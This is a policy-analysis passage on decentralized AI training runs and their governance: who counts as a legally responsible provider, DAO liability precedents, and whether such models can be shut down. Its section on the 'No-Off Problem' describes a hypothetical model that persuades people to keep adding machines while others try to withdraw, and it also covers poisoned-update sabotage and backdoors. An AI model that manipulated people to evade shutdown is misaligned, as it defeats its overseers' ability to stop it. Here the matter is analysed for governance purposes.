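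Avraham and colleagues write that the network behind Pluralis-8B "must remain leaderless during training". They also describe the Authorizer as "a single admission and trust authority". Both descriptions make sense once the steps of joining are clear:

1. A contributor's machine asks to join, and the Authorizer checks its hardware, connection, software and identity.
2. The machine waits in a queue and downloads the current parameters.
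3. The Authorizer assigns it to a stage of the model that needs more machines.
4. The Authorizer signs a credential that links the node's identity to a cryptographic key and has an expiry time.
5. Whenever two nodes connect, each checks the Authorizer's signature on the other's credential and makes the other prove that it holds the matching secret key.

The fifth step needs no contact with the Authorizer. Nodes can recognize one another and exchange work without passing anything through a central machine, and in that sense nobody leads the training. But the credentials last only a short time, so Pluralis can expel a node without access to the contributor's machine. It can decline to renew the node's credential, and the other nodes will then refuse to connect to it.

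Pluralis could also change the hardware requirements, the joining rate and the limit on participants during the run. It trained alone for the first 5,000 of about 60,000 steps, then admitted up to 60 contributors at a time. It accepted only consumer graphics cards and one type of datacenter card, partly to show that the system could work without more powerful machines. Of the 612 clients that asked to join, counted by internet address, 208 got in. Nearly all the refusals happened because the run was full, so they show that the run was open to anyone only within limits the company set, but don't suggest that it favored particular applicants.

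Screening participants before they join matters more because the system has few other protections. Pluralis says in its online documentation for Agora that defenses against participants who join to disrupt training are future work.

Pluralis also supplied much of the computing power. During the run's fastest stretch, the pooled GPUs had a theoretical speed of 39,749 trillion operations per second. Pluralis ran the first and last stages alone on 24 nodes, which accounted for 30% of this speed. It had another 20 nodes in the middle stages, and if those were as fast, it supplied about 56% of the total. It could afford this because it had outside investors, from whom it had raised $7.6 million, according to Fortune (2025).

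Avraham and colleagues claim in their paper's summary that "no single party ever possesses the full weights". This was true of the contributors but not of Pluralis, which saved a copy of the parameters every 500 steps. The company was therefore well placed to meet a developer's usual legal duties. It could test the model, keep records and control who received a copy.

Pluralis' *What is Agora?* describes a later run, Pluralis-13B from September 2026, in which participants' nodes passed work directly to one another instead of through central trainer programs. Moving data in a less centralized way doesn't change who sets the rules, and Pluralis still describes itself as the host of these runs.

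### Covenant AI's break with Bittensor

Covenant-72B had no equivalent of the Authorizer, but its participants depended on the validator, on Cloudflare's storage and on the Bittensor network, which kept the register of participants and paid them. Each participant uploaded to its own storage space at Cloudflare, and each space was probably tied to a customer account.

Bittensor divides its projects into "subnets", each with its own token. Buying or selling a subnet's token affects how much of Bittensor's newly issued currency, known as emissions, the subnet receives. Covenant-72B ran on Subnet 3.

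On April 9, 2026, a month after announcing the model, Covenant AI left the Bittensor network. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of controlling the network while claiming he no longer ran it. The two had worked together, and both helped write the 2025 paper that introduced Gauntlet, the validator's scoring system.

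Three people jointly hold the keys needed to approve upgrades to Bittensor. Dare called this "decentralization theatre" because, he alleged, Steeves effectively controlled the group and made changes whenever he liked. He also accused Steeves of suspending emissions to Covenant AI's subnets, taking away the team's power to moderate its own channels, shutting down its subnet infrastructure, and selling large amounts of tokens during conflicts to pressure the company. Bittensor's main token, TAO, fell from $338 to $285 within two hours of the announcement.

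Steeves replied the next day. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) gives his answers:

- **Emissions.** He said that he had no power to suspend them. He had sold some of his tokens in Covenant AI's three subnets because, he said, they weren't running, and this affected emissions in the same way as anyone else's sale.
- **Moderation.** He said that he had temporarily stopped Dare from deleting posts, because Dare was removing honest criticism, and had later restored the ability. He said Dare never lost the role of moderator.
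- **Infrastructure.** He said he didn't know what the accusation meant.
- **Token sales.** He said the sales came to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams.

He did not answer the broader claim that he controlled the three-person group. The Block reported both sides without establishing who was right.

The two accounts of the emissions are partly compatible. Steeves may have been unable to turn off a subnet's income directly but still have reduced it by selling tokens. He acknowledged that his trades were bound to attract attention, so even a small sale might have influenced other investors. On the evening Covenant AI left, he also announced that Bittensor would introduce a new system for deciding who owns a subnet, based on how long a team commits its tokens. The announcement is some evidence that he had more influence than an ordinary token holder, though it doesn't prove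 that he could impose the change alone.

Covenant-72B was already finished, and its weights were public under the permissive Apache license, so the dispute couldn't affect anyone's access to the model. A similar dispute halfway through a run could have cut participants' pay. Regulators may therefore have reason to contact the people who control a network's rewards and upgrades, even if those people have never trained a model.

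### Who is a provider under the EU's AI Act?

The AI Act defines a provider as a person, company, public authority or "other body" that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. A provider need not charge for the model but must supply it as part of a commercial activity, so some hobbyists may not count as providers.

This definition doesn't mention who owns the chips. A company that rents all its GPUs can be the provider, and a person who only lends a GPU normally isn't, because they neither direct the development nor release the model.

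The European Commission's 2025 guidelines apply the definition to several arrangements. If one company has another build a model for it and then markets the model, the first company is the provider. If a developer uploads a model to a repository run by someone else, the developer is the provider, not the repository. When a consortium develops a model, the provider is usually its coordinator but may be the consortium itself, depending on the facts.

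The Act exempts providers of open-source models from preparing technical documentation and, if they are outside the EU, from appointing a representative there. To qualify, a provider must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a license that lets people use, change and share the model freely. The provider also can't make money from access to the model. It can sell optional support, but it can't require businesses to pay for a license. The duties on copyright and the summary of training data still apply, and the exemptions don't cover models with systemic risk.

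Someone who modifies an existing model can also become a provider. The guidelines suggest that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, which for Covenant-72B would be about $1.6\times10^{23}$ FLOP. The new provider's duties would cover only the modification. Ordinary fine-tuning falls far below the one-third threshold, so the original provider would remain responsible for the general-purpose model.

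### Who is a developer under American law?

California's SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, more computing power than the law's threshold. Frontier developers must publish information about a new model when they release it and report serious safety incidents to the state. Those whose revenue exceeds a set amount must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

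The words "initiated the training of" seem to fit a decentralized run, since they could cover a company that starts a run on other people's machines. The second part of the definition is less clear, because it refers to computing power that "the person has used". A company that writes the software, sets the goal and collects the results could reasonably count as using its contributors' chips, but no court has ruled on this. The contributors almost certainly fall outside the definition, because each supplies only a tiny fraction of the computing power needed to meet the threshold.

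Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for federal regulation by early December 2026, none of which was law. According to a comparison in Transformer that month, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in what a developer would have to do:

| Proposal | Main feature | Difficulty for an open run |
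|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Someone has to submit the model for evaluation |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Approval before an advanced model's release | Participants may hold the model before anyone releases it |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies, and liability for developers | There may be no company to enter, or many possible developers |

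The MONITOR Act faces the most concrete difficulty. Everyone who trained Covenant-72B had a full copy of the model throughout training, and anyone with suitable hardware could join. If a future run worked the same way, approval at the official release would come too late to keep the model from the public. A regulator would have to treat opening the run as a release, or require approval for each major checkpoint.

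Liability under the SAFE AI Act would depend heavily on who counts as a developer. If the term covers only the organizer, contributors could lend their chips with little legal risk. If it covers everyone who helped train the model, a person with one graphics card could face claims over a system they had no power to change, so few people would volunteer. A definition based on control over the model, data or release would place liability on the people who could have prevented any harm.

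### A run led by a company

For a run like Covenant-72B, the provider is fairly easy to identify. Covenant AI chose the design and data and published the model in its own name. If the release counts as commercial supply in the EU, Covenant AI is the likely provider, and leaving Bittensor doesn't change that. Cloudflare only stored files, much like the repository in the Commission's example.

Covenant-72B also seems likely to qualify for the open-source exemption, since anyone may download and use it for free. Covenant AI's subnets earned token rewards from Bittensor while the model was in training, but these probably wouldn't disqualify Covenant AI, because the Commission's examples of making money from a model concern conditions placed on its users.

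The summary of training data would be harder to get right. Covenant AI knows what text it assigned, but Gauntlet lets participants train on other text too. The company could describe the assigned text accurately and still leave out some of the data that shaped the model. A provider of a larger run might have to prohibit outside data, even though the ban would be hard to enforce.

Pluralis' *A Third Path* presents a business model in which contributors share the income from a model, and the company's researchers want to keep anyone from assembling the full weights. Such a model couldn't use the open-source exemption, because its weights would be private and its users would have to pay. In this respect the law would treat it like a closed commercial model, even if thousands of people had helped to train it. Pluralis-8B was too small for the general-purpose duties to apply in the normal case,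 so the exemption would matter only for a later model.

Even when a company leads the run, it can be unclear who the provider is, as with Consilience. Nous developed the model, but it was published from the Psyche Foundation's account. Nous could be the provider because it built and promoted the model, and so could the foundation if it had Nous develop the model and then released it under its own name. A regulator would need to see the agreements between them.

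### A consortium

Under the Commission's guidelines, the AI Alliance would most likely be the provider of a model from Project Tapestry, which it coordinates. The partners could instead set up a separate legal body to release the model, or the consortium as a whole could count as the provider. It would help the partners to settle this before training, because the duties are hard to divide afterwards.

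Tapestry's coordinator, for example, would have to publish a summary of training data that it had never inspected, because each partner keeps its data on its own premises so that the others can't see it. The coordinator would depend on each partner to describe its data honestly. A contract can require this and make a partner cover any fine that results from a false description, but the coordinator, as the provider, would still answer to the Commission.

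The fine could also be a poor match for the consortium's wealth. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If the provider is a small nonprofit, the maximum is €15 million. That might be more than the nonprofit owns but trivial for its richest members, who could owe nothing unless they had agreed to share the cost.

A partner that adapts the shared model for its own country would usually stay below the one-third limit. If the shared model took $3\times10^{24}$ FLOP to train, a partner could use up to $10^{24}$ FLOP on its own version without becoming the provider of a new general-purpose model. That is enough compute to change the model's behavior a lot, so although the limit is convenient for small partners, it is not a reliable way to decide who is responsible for a particular version.

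A consortium could train a model above SB 53's compute threshold and still avoid the law's heaviest duties. The revenue test adds together companies under common control, but independent partners aren't under common control just because they cooperate. If ten companies with $100 million each in annual revenue set up a nonprofit to train a model for them, the nonprofit could escape those duties even though the partners' revenue totals $1 billion. If each partner counted as a developer instead, a member as large as IBM would face the duties and the smaller ones wouldn't.

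### A protocol with no company behind it

Each of the four runs had a responsible company. In a run without one, anonymous programmers might publish code that sets the model and data in advance. A blockchain program would then admit and pay participants, and the nodes would share the finished weights among themselves.

European law would be hard to apply to such a run. The phrase "other body" in the definition of a provider might cover an unincorporated group, but the group would count as a provider only if it placed the model on the market in the course of a commercial activity. A regulator could more easily act against a company that built the model into a product, since that company has its own duties as the provider of an AI system. Under the guidelines, if a model's developer has clearly excluded the EU market, a company that brings the model into the EU as part of its own system also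 counts as the provider of the model itself. Extending this rule to models with no identifiable developer would be one way to ensure that someone is legally responsible for them.

American courts have dealt with groups that claimed to have no one in charge. A decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, is a group whose members typically vote with tokens and use blockchain software to carry out the results. Several federal judges in California have had to decide whether the law can treat a DAO as an organization and hold its members responsible for it.

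In August 2021, the company bZeroX handed control of its trading software to a DAO, later named Ooki DAO. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, sued the DAO in September 2022 for offering illegal trading. It delivered the legal papers through the help chat on the DAO's website and posted a notice in its online forum. Judge William Orrick also had the agency serve the company's two founders, whom it could identify as token holders. In December he ruled that the DAO had received proper notice and that the CFTC could sue it as an unincorporated association, a group of people with a common purpose and no formal legal structure.

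In June 2023, Judge Orrick entered a default judgment against Ooki DAO because nobody had appeared in court to defend it. He imposed a penalty of $643,542, banned the DAO from trading and ordered it to take down its website, but he didn't decide whether individual voters had to pay. In a separate settlement with the founders, the CFTC had taken the position that members who voted were personally liable. Summer Mersinger, one of its commissioners, objected that this theory would punish people for taking part in governance.

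A second case about the same trading software involved a harm closer to those people fear from AI. In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, users who had lost money in a hack sued for negligence, arguing that the people behind the software had failed to secure it. In March 2023, a federal court in San Diego allowed the claim to go ahead on the theory that holders of governance tokens were partners in a business.

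Lido is software that pools people's cryptocurrency to earn rewards. Andrew Samuels, who had lost money on Lido's tokens, sued the Lido DAO and several investment firms that had invested in it, alleging that they sold unregistered securities. In November 2024, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that Samuels had made a plausible case that Lido was a general partnership. Under California law, people who run a business for profit as co-owners form a partnership even if they never intended to, and each partner can be liable for all its debts.

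The judge allowed the claims against Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly to proceed because Samuels alleged that they had actively helped run Lido. He dismissed the claims against a fourth investor, Robot Ventures, because the complaint said too little about its role. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish that any of the firms was a partner.

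These decisions make it unlikely that a training network could avoid American courts just by having no registered company. They also suggest that active governance carries more legal risk than passive participation. In a network like Bittensor, people who control upgrades or direct large token holdings would be more exposed than someone who runs a node for a week.

The analogy is weakest for volunteers. Ooki and Lido were financial businesses, whereas people who train a model together and give it away may have no business to co-own. California law doesn't make members of a nonprofit association liable for its debts just because they belong to it. The CFTC could also rely on a statute that expressly defines "person" to include associations. The vetoed California bill SB 1047 would have done something similar for AI by covering any "group of persons acting in concert".

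Paid contributors fall between these cases. California law presumes that people who share a business's profits are partners, unless they receive the profits as payment for services. Covenant-72B's participants earned tokens for useful updates, which looks like payment for services. Contributors who owned a lasting share of a model's income, as Pluralis proposes, would look more like partners. They could reduce the risk of being treated as partners by putting the model in a company or another recognized legal form. Since 2024, Wyoming has offered such a form to nonprofit DAOs with at least 100 members. It protects members from personal liability and gives courts an organization to hold responsible.

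## Can a decentralized model be shut down, and is decentralization safer?

A regulator who knows who is responsible for a model may still want to stop it because people are misusing it or it behaves dangerously. How hard this is depends on whether the target is a training run, published copies of the weights (the trained parameters), or a model that exists only as pieces spread over a network.

| To stop | A company's closed model | An ordinary open-weight model | A decentralized model |
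|---|---|---|---|
| The training run | Order the company to stop | Order the developer to stop | Order the organizer to stop, if there is one |
| The finished weights | The company can withhold or delete them | Nobody can recall them | Nobody can recall them once they are public |
| Use of the model | The company closes access | Large hosts can close access, but private use continues | If the model exists only in pieces, every holder of at least one piece has to leave |

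### How fast a company's model can go offline

In June 2026, the US government took Anthropic's two most advanced models offline worldwide with a letter to the company. The letter, received on June 12, ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had to disable both models for every customer to ensure it complied. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported the next day that both models were off and that a US official had confirmed the letter.

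It was an "is-informed" letter, which notifies a particular company that it needs an export license. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes applying export controls to AI models and to providing access to them as unprecedented.

The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30, and Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5 (Bove, 2026). According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, the company had agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. The department can reimpose the restrictions if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments.

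### Stopping a training run

A company's training run is about as easy to stop when it spans several sites as when it uses only one, because the same managers control all the chips. The best-documented decentralized runs also had people who could have ended them. Pluralis could have switched off the 24 nodes that held the first and last stages of Pluralis-8B, or stopped the Authorizer from renewing contributors' credentials. Covenant-72B needed a validator to select updates and Cloudflare to store them. Losing either would have halted the run, at least until someone found a replacement.

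Each Pluralis contributor held only a slice of the model, which was useless alone, while each Covenant-72B participant had a full copy of the partly trained model and could have published it or continued training with anyone willing to join. If a regulator had stopped the Covenant-72B run nine-tenths of the way through, about 20 participants would have kept a model with most of the finished version's abilities. An order to stop this kind of run is therefore much more useful in the first weeks than in the last.

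### Recalling published weights

Nobody can recall weights once they are released. A website can remove the files, but people keep the copies they have downloaded. This applies equally to LLaMA-2-70B and Covenant-72B.

Kryś and colleagues argue that governments can still intervene, because running an open-weight model at large scale takes specialized chips that usually sit in datacenters and that most people can't afford. Small-scale use is much harder to prevent. At 16 bits per parameter, Covenant-72B takes up 145 gigabytes, which fits on two H100s. With its parameters rounded to 4 bits, it takes up about 36 gigabytes and fits on two gaming cards with 24 gigabytes each.

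### Running a model across many machines

Decentralized inference means running a finished model on machines that belong to different people. Kryś and colleagues worry that it could remove large datacenters as a point of intervention. Petals, an early system of this kind, splits a model's layers between servers in a pipeline, the same arrangement used to train Pluralis-8B. The user's computer chooses a token from the final output, and the pipeline runs again for the next one.

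Each server stores its calculations for earlier tokens, and these are lost if it drops out. In Petals, the system described in *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (2023), the user's computer keeps a copy of everything it sends to each server. If a server fails, the computer sends the same data to a replacement, which redoes the lost calculations. In a test with a 7.1-billion-parameter model and 1,024 tokens, a 1% chance of failure in each transfer slowed Petals from 10.7 tokens per second to 2.2, while a system that restarted after every failure did not finish within an hour. Shutting down a few servers would therefore slow such a network without stopping it.

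The table gives measured speeds for this and newer systems.

| System | Model | Machines | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petals | BLOOM, 176 billion parameters | 14 servers in Europe and North America | 0.8 tokens per second for one user |
| None (local comparison) | BLOOM, 176 billion parameters | One machine with three A100s | 2.5 tokens per second for one user |
| Petals | Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | Participants' machines | Up to 6 tokens per second for one user |
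| BloomBee | LLaMA, 30 billion parameters | Three GPUs in California, New Jersey and Canada | 108 tokens per second over 32 requests |
| Parallax | Qwen3, 32 billion parameters | Seven consumer GPUs in several datacenters | About 0.4 requests per second |

The Llama 2 figure comes from Petals' *Run LLMs at home, BitTorrent-style*. *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes BloomBee, a system built on Petals that ran about a fifth faster than Petals on the same three GPUs. In another test, BloomBee produced 67 tokens per second over connections limited to 20 megabits per second. *Parallax* (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes its test machines as volunteer nodes, but they were in datacenters with an average delay of only 10 milliseconds between them. Home machines would probably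 be slower.

These speeds are fast enough for a slow chatbot or for processing documents overnight, which is the kind of work Chen and colleagues have in mind. BloomBee generated 108 tokens per second in total, but only 3.4 per second for each request. An AI agent that needed a million tokens to finish a task would take almost three and a half days at that rate.

A frontier-sized model would be slower still. With 2 trillion parameters rounded to 4 bits each, it would fill 42 gaming cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each. If each transfer between cards took 25 milliseconds, the network delay alone would add about a second per token. Serving many users at once would raise the network's total output but wouldn't shorten the delay per token.

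### A model that nobody holds in full

Petals, BloomBee and Parallax run models that anyone can download, so the weights would still be available if the network were shut down. A model that exists only in separate pieces would be easier to eliminate in one respect, because it would stop working if every copy of any one piece disappeared. None of the four main training runs produced such a model, since even Pluralis kept full copies.

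Suppose a model has $S$ stages and $R$ copies of each, all on different participants' machines, and each participant leaves with probability $q$. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one copy of every stage remains is

$$P = (1-q^R)^S.$$

With 7 stages and 16 copies of each, the model has an 82% chance of surviving even if each participant is 80% likely to leave. If each is 90% likely to leave, the chance falls to 24%. The surviving network would be much slower, but new machines could copy the remaining pieces and restore its speed.

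A regulator would do better to target a single stage, because removing its 16 holders would stop the whole model, whereas removing 16 randomly chosen participants would hardly matter. But the regulator would need to know who held that stage. To make the model harder to steal, Long and colleagues propose assigning nodes to stages at random without revealing which stage each one holds, and this would also make a shutdown more difficult.

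Extra copies help a network survive when nodes leave, but they also make its weights easier to steal. Under Long and colleagues' approximate formula, doubling the number of copies in a seven-stage network makes an attacker with a fixed share of the nodes 128 times as likely to collect a usable set of stages. A network whose weights must stay secret therefore has a reason to limit the number of copies, but having fewer copies also makes it easier to shut down.

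### The No-Off Problem

In *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, Long (2024), who works at Pluralis, proposes that people supply computing power to such a network in exchange for part ownership of a model that never leaves it. If the network trains and runs a very capable model, nobody acting alone can halt it, which is the No-Off Problem. A few managers can cut the power to a datacenter, but the network keeps running as long as enough machines remain to hold the model.

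Long's worst case is a model that can influence people, either because its training went wrong or because its makers designed it that way. It could persuade new participants to add machines while others were trying to withdraw theirs. A useful model would also earn income for its contributors, which would discourage them from leaving and attract newcomers to replace those who did.

Long writes that everyone would have to withdraw within a short time to shut the model down. That is true if each participant holds the whole model. If each holds only part of it, losing every copy of one part is enough, though uncoordinated departures are unlikely to cause that.

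Long suggests sabotaging a decentralized model during training. If the network checks only some updates and confiscates a deposit from anyone it catches cheating, a government could keep joining, sending harmful updates and losing deposits until the model is ruined. This would fail if the network could check all work almost perfectly and with little compute. Long thinks the only option left might then be physical, such as disrupting communications.

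Sabotage is a poor way to shut down a model. The participants could restore a saved copy, and a competitor or criminal could use the same method against a harmless model. Sabotage also becomes less effective as networks get better at checking updates, so a network that is well protected against poisoned updates is harder for a government to stop.

Current runs are small enough that a government could easily outnumber the participants. An average round of Covenant-72B used updates from about 17 participants, and renting as many chips as they had would cost about $20,000 a day. Gauntlet would still reject updates that clearly made the model worse, so a saboteur would need to submit updates whose harm was harder to detect.

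Short-lived credentials like Pluralis's could offer another way to shut down a model. For example, nine independent organizations could share the power to renew the credentials, and nodes would stop connecting to one another unless at least five approved the renewal. Participants could rewrite their software to ignore the credentials, but they would have to persuade enough others to do the same. The arrangement would also give a few organizations the kind of control that supporters of decentralization want to avoid.

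Kryś and colleagues reported in 2025 that people in the field recognized the No-Off Problem but had no clear solution. They think it is more serious for AI agents, which can act on their own.

### Does shared control reduce the danger?

Long calls the No-Off Problem the most significant long-term risk of these networks, but argues that they would still make advanced AI safer overall. Long's reasons are that everyone could see how the model was trained, many people would share control, and changes would need their continued cooperation. Pluralis builds such systems and has an interest in this conclusion, so each reason deserves scrutiny.

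Making a model's design, data and a record of all changes public helps outsiders look for hidden dangerous behavior, but it doesn't guarantee that they will find it. Long goes too far in arguing that this would remove the risk. Covenant-72B's participants could train on unassigned text, and a planted backdoor can leave a model's average loss almost unchanged.

Openness also doesn't require decentralization, since the Marin project published its training process while using ordinary clusters. Keeping the weights secret to protect participants' income would make some safety research harder, because outsiders could study the training recipe and the model's answers but couldn't freely examine the weights.

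Contributors to the four main runs had little influence over the design or data. Long proposes to change this by giving contributors ownership in proportion to the computing they supply, but acknowledges that those with more computing power would have more influence. Under that rule, Pluralis would probably have held a majority in its own run. The people a model might harm would have no vote unless they also contributed.

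In Long's design, changing or misusing the model would require the participants' cooperation, which they could refuse. Their ability to refuse is a real check on a project that needs most of its members, but a weaker one on a finished model, because a minority could keep running it. Those who objected most strongly might also leave first, which would make the remaining group less likely to agree to a shutdown.

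When a model's weights are public, anyone can train away its safeguards. Long argues that unextractable weights would prevent this. That would be a clear advantage over an open-weight model, but not over a company's closed one. Unextractable weights may not be enough, though, because Petals lets users fine-tune a model they don't hold by training a small add-on locally while the servers calculate the gradients. A network would have to refuse or supervise such requests, as a company can.

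Long expects companies to feel less pressure to cut corners if cooperation produces better models than competition. For that to happen, a shared network would need more computing power than any company. The argument also assumes that one network would dominate. But Covenant AI and Macrocosmos have already run rival projects, and networks that pay their contributors from a model's income would have commercial reasons to compete.

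Shared control could therefore prevent some abuses by a single owner, but Long gives little reason to think it would make a dangerous model easier to stop. That part of the argument depends on participants noticing the danger, agreeing about it and giving up their income at roughly the same time.

### Which benefits already exist?

Reducing the concentration of power is probably the most ambitious aim. Long gives the example of AI tutors. If most students used tutors built on a few companies' models, those companies could shape how a generation thinks about politics and economics, and smaller countries would depend on models they had little influence over. Kryś and colleagues cite similar arguments that wide access to AI could protect people and nations from losing economic and political power.

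A decentralized model would have to be competitive to make much difference here. Long thinks payments could attract enough machines, and notes that Bitcoin mining drew about 17 gigawatts in 2022, roughly 70 times what the 350,000 H100s Meta planned to own by the end of 2024 would draw. Epoch AI also considered Bitcoin, but thinks decentralized runs are unlikely to catch up this decade. By mid-2025, the leading startups in the field had raised about $145 million, around 6% of the cost of a run the size of Grok 4's at Covenant-72B's prices.

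Even a weaker jointly trained model could be valuable if companies stopped publishing their own models. Long expects them to stop because giving away a model that costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train isn't sustainable. Jointly trained models could then be one of the few alternatives to paying a large company for access. Kryś and colleagues point out that decentralized training would then also matter more for the spread of dangerous abilities.

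Other benefits don't depend on reaching the frontier. Project Tapestry's partners have trained small shared models without handing over their files, although the project's privacy protections are unfinished. Kryś and colleagues think access to private data could make models more personal and better suited to local conditions. A hospital might prefer a model that has learned from patients like its own, even if other models are stronger.

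People without datacenters can already use these systems. Fully fine-tuning BLOOM would take almost 3 terabytes of GPU memory, but a Petals user can adapt it with a single consumer GPU because other people's machines hold most of the model. *PlanetServe*, by Fang, Hua and colleagues, describes another network designed for small organizations and individuals who want to test and run their own models.

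The June 2026 order made continuity the most visible benefit of decentralization. Anthropic said that Fable 5 had reached hundreds of millions of people, and they all lost access because of a dispute between one company and one government. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and argued that the EU needed its own AI. *OpenTela* (Yao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for combining computing clusters, motivated partly by countries that want to run models for public services on infrastructure they control.

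An ordinary open-weight model on a local server offers much of the same protection. Decentralized inference adds protection when no participant has enough machines to run the model alone, and decentralized training adds it when no suitable open model exists. Neither would have given Anthropic's customers a replacement as capable as the models they lost. A government could also order people in its territory to leave a network, but it would first have to find them.

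Decentralization protects a model from shutdown whether or not the shutdown is justified. A network that kept a hospital's model running during a political dispute could also keep a dangerous model running after everyone outside the network agreed it should stop.

### Marginal risk

Kryś and colleagues take no position on whether decentralization is good or bad. They recommend judging it by its marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people can already do with existing models and other tools. For example, if an attacker has a 2% chance of success with existing tools and a 2.1% chance with a new model, the marginal risk is 0.1 percentage points. Better defenses can reduce this risk. Kryś and colleagues think governments may not need to intervene if those defenses are good enough and decentralized models stay well behind the frontier.

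By this test, publishing Covenant-72B probably added very little risk. Its scores on general benchmarks were close to those of LLaMA-2-70B, which had been public since 2023. But these benchmarks are only indirect evidence, because they don't measure how much a model would help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a weapon.

Anthropic used similar reasoning against the June order. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. In a demonstration the company reviewed, the method found a few minor, known software flaws, which Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a workaround. If so, Fable 5 added little risk in that respect. Anthropic had a commercial interest in saying this, but the government's letter contained no details to weigh against it.

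The comparison becomes more complicated when some models can be withdrawn and others can't. The government could also have contacted OpenAI about GPT-5.5, and that same month OpenAI limited the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. A model with the same abilities on a leaderless network would have added no new ability while the companies' models were available, but it would have remained after the government restricted them. A fair test of marginal risk therefore has to cover what people could still use after a shutdown, as well as what they can use today.

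The starting date of the comparison also matters. If ten successive models each add 0.1 percentage points to an attacker's chance of success, each release looks harmless compared with the one before, but together they add one percentage point. Comparing each new model with a fixed starting point would reveal the total increase.

The danger from decentralized training depends partly on which models ordinary developers release. A decentralized model could be years behind the frontier and still be capable enough to help with a serious attack. It would add little danger if an equally capable open-weight model were already public. But if companies had kept all such models closed, it could be the first model that capable that no government could withdraw.
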